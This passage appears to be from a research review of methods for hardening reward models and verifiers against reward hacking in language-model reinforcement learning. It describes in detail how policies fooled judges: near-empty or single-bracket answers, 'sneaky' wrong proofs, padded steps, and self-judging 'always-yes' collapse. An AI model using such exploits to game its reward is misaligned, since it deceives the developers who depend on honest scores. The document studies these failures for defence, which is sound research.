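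Later work has tried to fix parts of the method. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the original guarantee covers only linear models. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) cites newer versions that add an information bottleneck, use Bayesian methods or treat the trade-off between error and invariance differently. These versions still rely on differences between environments, so they can't identify a shortcut that works equally well in every environment.

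### A policy is not just another environment

IRM is meant to produce a model with low error in every environment that changes to irrelevant features could create, however extreme. This is one property a verifier needs. A policy that adds a phrase to every solution creates such an environment, and a verifier that ignored the phrase would be unaffected.

But a policy also changes features that hardly varied in the verifier's training sources. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy ended up writing responses that were just a single bracket. Ordinary collections of solutions contain no such responses, so an invariance penalty would have had no examples from which to correct the judge's score for them. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem concerns outputs similarly far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that the verifier overrates, whereas a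 new hospital or country differs from those in the training data for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes.

A policy can also break the relation that IRM assumes to be stable. Suppose solutions with consistent arithmetic are correct 90% of the time in every source. IRM will keep this feature because its relation to correctness doesn't vary. If the policy then learns to solve an easier problem than the one set, its arithmetic can be consistent and its answers wrong. The 90% figure no longer holds, although the feature was never a shortcut by IRM's definition. The theory of Arjovsky and colleagues covers only environments in which the causes of the label predict it as well as before, so it excludes this case.

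Neither the IRM papers nor the related work on reward models includes a policy trained against a verifier of reasoning that was trained with IRM. The closest experiment used simulated robots. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) learned a reward function from demonstrations of a task, treating each demonstrator as an environment and adding the IRM penalty. They then changed physical properties of the simulation, such as the robot's mass, trained policies from scratch on the learned reward, and measured the true reward.

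Policies trained on the IRM reward generally earned more true reward than policies trained on the unpenalized reward. When Ovinnikov and colleagues varied the robot's mass, the penalty helped over a wide range of changes in three of five tasks and did no harm in the other two. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each task and reported the best settings, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The experiment is a closed-loop test, but it examines whether a reward still works after the physics changes. It doesn't show how long the reward would hold up against a policy that can write any text.

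### Measuring the shortcuts and discouraging them

Methods for language-model rewards mostly don't use environments. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) instead measures the shortcuts directly. Its method, PRISM, calculates each response's length and variety of vocabulary, and uses GPT-4o to rate qualities such as flattery. In theory, PRISM treats a change in one of these features as a transformation that should leave the reward unchanged, much as rotating a photograph leaves its subject unchanged.

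In practice, PRISM changes the usual ranking loss in two ways:

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋ − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, fⱼ)².

Here r₊ and r₋ are the rewards of the better and worse responses, and K is close to 1 when the two have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when those features differ greatly. The first term therefore requires a larger margin for pairs in which the measured shortcuts can't explain the preference. The second term penalizes any correlation between the reward r and a shortcut feature fⱼ within a training batch.

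A verifier's scores can correlate with a feature even when the verifier is invariant to it. If correct proofs tend to be longer because they leave nothing out, a perfect verifier's scores will correlate with length, even though adding empty sentences to a proof wouldn't change its score. PRISM would penalize that verifier for the correlation. PRISM also treats GPT-4o's rating of how helpful a response is as a shortcut feature, although that rating is close to what the reward model is supposed to measure.

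PRISM averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best alternative in the same table, and scored 93.1% on reasoning. On RM-Bench, which pairs responses that differ subtly in content or style, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. Its scores there had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. But on RM-Bench's hardest level, where the wrong response has the more impressive style, it picked the right one only 46.9% of the time, worse than chance. Removing the correlation with three measured features evidently didn't stop style from affecting the model's choices.

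Ye and colleagues also report better win rates for policies obtained with best-of-8 selection and DPO, though neither involves a long reinforcement learning run. They acknowledge that their method works better when the shortcuts are known in advance.

### Repairing a finished reward model

Two other methods correct a reward model after training. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, address PRMs that give high scores to wrong solutions. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and use these features to find what distorts the scores. They then apply backdoor adjustment, a standard tool of causal inference. In general form, it replaces the score of a solution s with

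Σ_z P(z) × E[score | s, z],

where z is the state of the distorting feature. For example, suppose a PRM would score a solution 0.9 if its tone were confident and 0.5 if it weren't, and 30% of all solutions are confident. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, whatever the tone of this particular solution.

Song and colleagues report that the adjustment improved final accuracy on mathematics problems without retraining the PRM. They used the PRM to choose among reasoning paths and left the policy unchanged, so the result is closer to best-of-N than to a closed-loop test. The adjustment also can correct only for distorting features that the autoencoder has recovered.

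Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score as r = w·h from the model's internal representation h of the response. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that contains a specific flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For each type of flaw that a reward model handled badly, they took the training pairs in which it preferred the hacked response and averaged the difference between the two representations. This gives a direction in the model's internal space. With P as the projection onto all such directions, the new weights are

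w_new = w − αPw.

Setting α to 1 removes the effect of these directions on the score. The chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50 across the eight reward models, so every edit reversed the preference, which penalizes the features of known hacks instead of making the score invariant to them. With α = 2.5, a difference between two responses that used to add 1 point through these directions now subtracts 1.5.

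The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the good response, averaged over the eight models. For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers mixed one benchmark pair with every five general preference pairs.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited with HARVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types of flaw used for the edit | 62% | 70% | 86% |
| Other types in the same benchmark | 80% | 82% | 81% |
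| RM-Bench, hardest level | 56% | 57% | 62% |

The edit worked well on the flaws it targeted. Results on other flaws barely changed, and they got worse in three of the eight models. The improvement on RM-Bench suggests some wider benefit, but half of it comes from a single model, and Liu, Bo and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. Mathematics accuracy on that benchmark rose in five models and fell in three.

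They did not train a policy against any edited model. Each edit removed or reversed at most four directions, and the reward still depends on all the others. A policy could learn to produce wrong answers that score well along the remaining directions.

### Separating the features inside the model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only test of these methods in which a language model was trained by reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. Its reward model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation into a "causal" part with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part with 512, and computes the reward from the causal part only.

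Training adjusts a second small network to predict the preferred response from the non-causal part, and adjusts the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. This pushes information about which response is preferred out of the non-causal part. Other loss terms limit how much information each part can carry and require the two together to reconstruct the original representation.

It isn't obvious why this should remove shortcuts. If length predicts the preferred response in the training data, the second network can use it, so the training objective favors moving length from the non-causal part to the causal one. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can recover the true causal features, but they assume data from varied environments and a representation that doesn't depend on the environment. The training procedure doesn't use environment labels or enforce that independence.

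The experiments are more encouraging than this argument suggests. In one, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the others in the training data. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points on a test set where the phrase was uninformative.

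The reward models for mathematics were built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so they act as verifiers. Policies were then trained with PPO, and the accuracy of their final answers was tracked. GoalRM, one of the comparison models, learns its representation from contrasts between good and bad responses, and InfoRM limits the information in an undivided representation. In each table cell, the first figure is for datasets like the training data and the second is for other datasets.

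| Reward model | Picks the correct solution | Lowers its score when a right answer is made wrong | Policy's accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 66.9%; 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9%; 83.0% | 65.0% | 67.8%; 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%; 82.2% | 70.1% | 72.5%; 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%; 82.5% | 29.1% | 48.0%; 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%; 85.6% | 86.1% | 74.0%; 89.6% |

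CausalRM held up in this run, as accuracy and predicted reward moved together throughout training. Accuracy declined to varying degrees with the other reward models. The researchers repeated each experiment three times.

The ordinary model and InfoRM picked correct solutions about equally often on fixed data, but the policy trained on the ordinary model improved slightly while the one trained on InfoRM collapsed. The counterfactual test in the third column, which changed only the final answer, ranked the four reward models in the same order as their policies' final accuracy. InfoRM's score usually didn't fall when a right answer was changed to a wrong one, and the policy trained on it increasingly left out the boxed final answer, so part of its collapse came from missing answers rather than worse mathematics. Four reward models are too few to establish a rule, and the test edited the final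 answer, which is also what the researchers measured in the policy.

CausalRM beat GoalRM by only 1.5 points on familiar datasets and 1.1 on the others, so most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model didn't require separating causal from non-causal features. Yang and colleagues removed parts of CausalRM to see which ones mattered, but they tested those versions only on fixed data. They also tracked only final answers, so a policy could have learned to reach the same answers through faulty reasoning without changing any figure in the table.

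## Does training on known exploits or generated errors protect against new ones?

Developers can also strengthen a verifier by collecting answers that fool it, labeling them as incorrect and training it on them. They can use exploits they have already seen or train a second model to find new ones. The policy may still move to an exploit missing from the collection, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked a single pattern.

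### The judge that accepted near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started from a failed training run. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge was given the reference answers. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy gave the same response 94% of the time, a short phrase that introduced a thought process with nothing after it. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

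Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers, using five sets of questions. Some were only punctuation or a blank space, and the rest were a few words introducing a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted the ten answers 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%.

To train a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 judged answers that other researchers had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence, which usually just restated the task. They labelled these fragments wrong, checked that none matched the ten test patterns, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B. Multi-sub RM is the fair comparison because it has the same base model and prompt and was trained on the same data without the fragments.

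| Judge | False positives, average | False positives, worst case | VerifyBench accuracy | Accuracy on its harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

The fragments cost almost nothing in ordinary accuracy. Agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, went from 0.91 to 0.90.

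The added examples also made less difference than a comparison with the 72-billion-parameter judge would suggest, because Multi-sub RM already accepted very few near-empty answers on four of the five question sets. Nearly all the improvement came on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the average false-positive rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The rate for a blank answer there fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, although every added example was a full sentence, so the training did generalize, at least from one kind of near-empty answer to another.

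The repair is probably good enough for these ten patterns. The highest remaining rate is 2.9%, so GRPO would, on average, discourage all ten in a policy that solves at least a tenth of its problems.

Zhao and colleagues also searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to three known exploits. One of the phrases they found fooled GPT-4o on 50% of grade-school math questions, but they don't report testing Master-RM on these new phrases. They suggest studying phrases that come at the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work. The fragments don't cover these.

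Changing the judge's prompt sometimes works as well as retraining it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate on the grade-school questions fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. The rate fell less on NaturalReasoning, from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need the question to decide whether two open-ended answers agree.

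### Was the repaired judge used to train a policy?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Master-RM is safe to use as a judge in reinforcement learning, but they don't report training a policy against it. Even if a run with Master-RM succeeded, it wouldn't show that the fragments were the reason, because the failed run used a different judge. Showing that would require a matching run with Multi-sub RM.

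One run per verifier might not be enough to show whether a repair worked. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge against which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. If a repair to that judge had no effect, a single run would still have an even chance of avoiding collapse, but five runs would all avoid it only about 3% of the time.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a rare case in which developers trained an agent against a repaired judge. In search tasks, where the agent needs to write only one message to succeed, it learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers added a general check on the message's style and report no further reward hacking in later training, but they give no figures for the length of those runs or for true performance. Because they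 added a check instead of retraining the judge on examples of the exploit, the case is not evidence about whether such retraining works.

### Provers that try to fool the verifier

A fixed set of negative examples covers only the errors its designers thought of. Earlier work trained a model to search for errors that would fool a verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one model from the GPT-4 family solved grade-school math problems in two roles. It earned reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did.

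In each round of the game, Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then trained the prover in both roles against it. For the next round, they added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and retrained both models from their original starting points.

Their main aim was to make solutions easier for people to check, but they also measured how hard each verifier was to exploit. In one test, they trained a new prover on the verifier's score alone, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and counted the steps until its accuracy fell below 20%. They also tried two versions of the sneaky reward. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Against one with a thousandth, the score-only attack and one of the sneaky-reward attacks kept succeeding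 until round 4.

This is some of the best evidence that adversarial examples help in a closed loop. Every round used the same starting weights, number of solutions per problem and amount of verifier training. Only the mixture of solutions changed, so later verifiers probably held up longer because of the adversarial examples.

However, the method needs problems with known answers, and it counts any solution with the right final answer as correct. The experiments used a single, fairly easy dataset. Protection didn't always carry over between attacks. When the verifier learned from provers trained only to raise its score, its resistance to the two sneaky rewards improved in some cases but not in others.

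The game can also give the verifier a new shortcut. Under one version of the reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had come to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

### Looking for disagreement between reward models

For general instructions, there is usually no answer key to identify a successful attack. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model instead. They trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to write responses y that maximize

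R₁(y) − λR₂(y), provided that R₁(y) > T.

R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the other reward model, and T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. If λ is 10, a response that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ gives the adversary a reward of 21. A response that both models score well, with 2 on R₁ and 1.5 on R₂, gives it −13. The adversary is therefore rewarded for responses that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores very low.

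Disagreement between two reward models is informative about response quality only when it is large. It had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the adversary's responses.

The attack worked on some of the strongest reward models of the time. In each sampled pair, the reward model scored the adversary's response above an ordinary one. People preferred the ordinary response in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Each reward model had a different weakness. For instance, one did not penalize missing punctuation, and another did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text. Simply training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time.

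To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 adversarial responses with better-than-average ordinary ones, added the pairs to the original preference data and retrained from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

They also trained policies on the repaired reward models. With real preference data, these policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human preferences, the repair raised the best score only slightly but largely prevented the later decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which would not have predicted the difference.

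Lasting two to three times as long is a real gain, but the ordinary policy in the synthetic setting peaked after only about 50 steps. The fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs lasted about 450 iterations, although the tasks and batch sizes differed.

The measures of quality were also imperfect. Llama 405B, one of the models that graded the policies, had recognized only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as worse than ordinary responses, while people had recognized 83%. That Nemotron model was also a grader. A policy might have learned to exploit weaknesses that the graders shared with the repaired reward model.

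Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial examples and got worse with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar to one another. The whole process took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

### A generator of wrong steps

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the idea to individual reasoning steps. A generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it to introduce an error. A PRM then judges whether the new step is correct, and an automatic oracle supplies the true label. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and learn by reinforcement learning.

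| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator's average reward for wrong steps is the PRM's false-positive rate on those steps, so training the generator amounts to searching for wrong steps that the PRM accepts as correct.

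Juneja and colleagues alternate between training the generator and the PRM, updating each for five gradient steps while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct reference steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old errors.

Two models that learn against each other can go round in circles, with each undoing the other's progress. To reduce this, the update uses the previous gradient as well as the current one:

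z_next = z − η(2F(z) − F(z_previous)),

where z stands for both players' parameters, F for their gradients and η for the learning rate. Two further terms keep each player close to its starting point and its outputs varied. Juneja and colleagues prove that such a game converges to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but only under assumptions that neural networks need not satisfy. They don't claim to have found the equilibrium. Even if they had, the PRM would have no guarantee against errors that the generator can't produce.

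The generator's errors became more subtle during training. One problem involves a die numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, all its odd numbers double, and after an even roll, all its even numbers halve. The problem asks for the chance that the next roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. By step 3,000, it correctly found that the chance is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it gave the two cases equal weight and answered 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is 2/9. Every number in the calculation looks reasonable, and a template that corrupts single facts would be unlikely to produce this mistake.

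### What happened when a policy was trained on the result

Juneja and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems with three rewards. The first was the correctness of the final answer. The second added scores from the adversarially trained PRM to correctness, and the third instead added scores from a PRM trained with ReST-MCTS, an earlier method that gets its step labels by searching through possible solutions.

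| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Final answer and earlier PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Final answer and adversarial PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

The adversarial PRM also led the earlier one by 4.3 and 2.0 points on two smaller competition sets. Its lead was largest on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions unlike its training data. These results are the most direct evidence that adversarially generated steps can produce a useful reward for reasoning.

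The paper is weaker evidence about exploitation because it has no curve of the PRM's reward against true accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the two diverged during training or would have diverged later. The final-answer reward also pushed the policy toward accuracy. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point, which limited how much the policy could change.

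The PRM's part of the reward was the sum of its step scores, the same rule that led to early collapse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A solution with ten steps scored at 0.9 each gets 9 points from the PRM. If a correct final answer adds one point, padding the solution with extra steps could raise the reward much more than getting the answer right. The policy's accuracy suggests that padding didn't become a serious problem, but the paper doesn't report how long the solutions became.

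Juneja and colleagues also used the PRM to guide other models as they solved problems, without training them. The printed averages for these tests are unreliable. ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B has a printed average of 72.6%, but its five scores average 79.9%. They use the lower figure to argue that the earlier PRM becomes harmful with larger models, but that PRM beat the prompting baseline on four of the five benchmarks. A simple average of the individual scores across all four models puts the adversarial PRM about 2.3 points ahead of ReST-MCTS, not the 3.4 they claim.

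For GPT-OSS-120B, these tests include a comparison with a method labelled "Hard Neg.", presumably a PRM trained on a fixed set of hard negatives. It scored 91.2% on MATH500, compared with 91.4% for the adversarial PRM, and 79.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 89.4%. An adaptive generator therefore seems to matter more on harder problems, but Juneja and colleagues didn't include the "Hard Neg." method when they trained a policy.

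### What the adversary leaves out

An adversary can discover weaknesses nobody has listed. Bukharin and colleagues found a different flaw in each large reward model without specifying any in advance. An adversary also concentrates on mistakes the current verifier makes, while a fixed template keeps producing errors that the verifier may already have learned to catch.

But training against an adversary covers only the errors that the adversary can produce. The PRM trained by Juneja and colleagues accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. It also accepted a proof that needed a concave function for Jensen's inequality but applied the inequality outside the range where the function was concave. The oracle checks for violated theorem conditions, so Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to write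 such errors. The training problems may also have given the generator few theorems to misuse.

The oracle's rules also require a rewritten step to be between half and twice as long as the original and fairly similar to it in wording and meaning. These rules make the errors plausible, but they exclude the brackets, gibberish and empty introductions behind the worst failures in earlier training runs. A policy isn't bound by these rules and can produce any output that earns reward. Zhao and colleagues' fragments cover some of those near-empty answers but none of the subtle errors. Combining the two sources would be easy, though a policy could still find outputs that neither covers.

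The labels can also be wrong. The oracle compares each step with a reference, so it could mark a true statement wrong because it differs from the expected one. Its published formula also appears to count a step as wrong only if every check finds a fault. The miscounted die breaks no theorem and has no units, so the formula would not count it as wrong, and the rule used in practice was presumably different. Juneja and colleagues report no error rate for the oracle.

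Bukharin and colleagues' labels depend on the second reward model. If both reward models score a bad response highly, the adversary isn't rewarded for producing it, and the repaired model will keep rewarding it. The labels can also wrongly mark a response as worse than an ordinary one. In the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model, people did not prefer the ordinary response in about a fifth of the pairs. Training on such pairs would teach the reward model to penalize some responses that are no worse than ordinary ones.

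Even perfect labels can't teach a verifier distinctions that its features don't capture. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an automated search against a fixed learned verifier of programs stopped improving at a true reward of 0.178. Correcting the verifier with real outcomes after each round raised the result to 0.297, while the same search against an exact verifier reached 0.869. The learned verifier used only shallow features of the programs, which limited how much the corrections could help.

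An attack may also stop working because the adversary can't find the verifier's remaining weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues' adversary and policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the policies were probably no better than the adversary at finding weaknesses. But a developer may later use a hardened verifier to train a more capable model. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) accounts for this by repairing verifiers against one set of agents and testing them against stronger agents that weren't used in the repair.

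## Does updating the verifier, or limiting its influence, prevent exploitation?

If developers harden a verifier only before policy training, the verifier stays fixed while the policy changes, and the policy may learn to exploit any remaining weakness. Developers can instead keep training the verifier alongside the policy, or limit how much the verifier's score affects the policy.

### Retraining the reward model at every step

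*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) trained policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter reward model took the question, the reference answer and the response as input. Each training step updated the policy with GRPO, then the reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

The correct response in each pair is picked at random from the policy's own responses that Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, accepts. On a benchmark, Math-Verify accepted 345 of the 549 correct responses and only 15 incorrect ones, so it is a good source of correct examples, even though using it as the reward would leave many right answers unrewarded. A language model then rewrites the correct response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the answer no longer matches the reference. The reward model learns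 to score the correct response higher, using the usual ranking loss.

The check on the rewritten response is weaker than the check on the original. On the same benchmark, 204 of the 738 responses that Math-Verify rejected were correct, so a rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
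| No training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 54.93% and 38.91% for two of the Qwen averages, but the individual scores give the figures shown here.)

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. With an updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Both runs started from the same reward model, so this is good evidence that the updates prevented the collapse. VerifyBench would not have shown the difference, because the reward model scored 89.4% on it before policy training and stayed close to 89.7% throughout the updates.

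It is less clear why the updates worked. Hong and colleagues suggest that the reward model adapts as the policy changes. But the incorrect examples are rewritten correct solutions, so they may not resemble the outputs that fooled the fixed model. The extra training may also have taught the reward model to rely more on the final answer, since that is what differs within each pair. A run with the same number of updates on pairs prepared in advance would help separate these explanations.

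The method also gained only about half a point over using Math-Verify as the reward. It still needs Math-Verify and the reference answers, and it adds a second model to train and a language model to write the incorrect examples.

### From expert labels to automatic ones

A rule-based checker can't judge a proof written in ordinary language, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and then score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

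This reward had a loophole. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers closed it with a second model, the meta-verifier, which learned from expert ratings to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, R_score is 1 minus the distance from the expert's score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported by invented flaws earns little or nothing. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings too, so some of the increase could reflect analyses that merely suited it.

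A proof generator then learned from the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

R = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The self-assessment score is R_score × R_meta, with the verifier's score in place of the expert's. A worthless proof that the generator calls perfect gets a reward of 0. If the generator accurately describes the flaws instead, it gets up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

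Shao and colleagues updated the verifier between rounds of generator training, because better generators wrote proofs that were harder to check. To label the new proofs, they spent more computation on each one:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw m times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

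This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

Extra analyses help when the verifier finds a flaw only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that 16 independent analyses all miss it is only about 3%. But if the verifier never recognizes that kind of flaw, all 16 will miss it. The process will then label the proof correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept the flaw.

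The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians checked its best competition proofs, so training against the verifier clearly didn't end in empty or meaningless proofs. However, the experiments don't compare the model with one trained against a fixed verifier, so they don't show how much updating the verifier contributed.

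### When one model writes and judges

Using the same model as policy and verifier saves memory and keeps the verifier's training data up to date, but it also creates new ways for the model to earn reward without improving.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and compare pairs of them. The model gives each program a score v between 0 and 1, and test cases determine whether the program is correct (y = 1) or not (y = 0). For each program, the reward for judging is

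1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

averaged over the pair.

The 0.2 threshold prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the model scores every program 0.5. Without the threshold, that score would always earn a reward of 0.5. The risk of collapse is probably greatest early in training, because in theory a more decisive score earns more on average once the model can do better than guessing.

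The researchers call the other failure the empty solution loop. If the model also earns reward for judging pairs of wrong programs, it can write empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong. They therefore trained it to judge only pairs with at least one correct program.

With these rules, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on three coding benchmarks than a model trained only to write programs. It also chose better among its own programs than a model that had learned to judge using programs written before training began. This supports training a verifier on the current policy's outputs. But the test cases alone determined the reward for writing a program, so fooling the verifier could not increase that reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the verifier would hold up if its judgments were used as the reward.

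*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points, using rewards the model gave itself. The model judged its own responses against a checklist, and its reward was based on how many items it approved. It could raise that reward by writing better responses or by approving items more readily.

Without safeguards, training produced "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves almost everything. Its score on IFEval, a program-graded test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 steps. When a separate copy of the starting model acted as the judge, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps. That judge was too weak to improve the policy, but it caused no comparable drop. Updating the verifier without outside labels was apparently worse than leaving it unchanged.

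To train the model as a judge, Dash and colleagues added examples with known labels and examples from the model's recent responses, labeled by its own repeated votes. An example from a recent response counted as positive if at least 75% of the votes said that the response met a checklist item, and as negative if no more than 37.5% did. A penalty also discouraged "yes" votes on individual items when the response had failed the checklist as a whole.

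| Training after 100 steps | IFEval score |
| --- | --- |
| Known labels, strong penalty, 3 votes | 74.8% |
| Known labels, weaker penalty, 3 votes | 75.6% |
| Known labels and recent responses, 3 votes | 76.3% |
| Known labels and recent responses, 8 votes | 77.0% |

The safeguards produced small gains, but these runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would keep working in a longer run. A penalty that is too strong also suppresses correct "yes" verdicts. Separate judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters raised the policy's score to 82.4% and 84.0%, respectively, after 200 steps, so the policy did considerably worse judging itself than it did with a stronger judge.

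### Where the correct labels come from

The word "updating" covers very different arrangements in these four systems.

| System | What rewards the policy | What supplies the verifier's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | Updated reward model | Math-Verify and reference answers |
| Shao and colleagues | Proof verifier | Experts at first, then repeated automatic checks |
| Singh and colleagues | Test cases | Test cases |
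| Dash and colleagues | The policy's own judgments | Known labels and the policy's own votes |

Unlike reference answers and test cases, a verifier's own votes change as the policy changes. If 80% of those votes wrongly approve a response, the rule used by Dash and colleagues stores the response as a positive example, and the next update makes the same mistake more likely. The known labels counteract this only for errors similar to those they cover.

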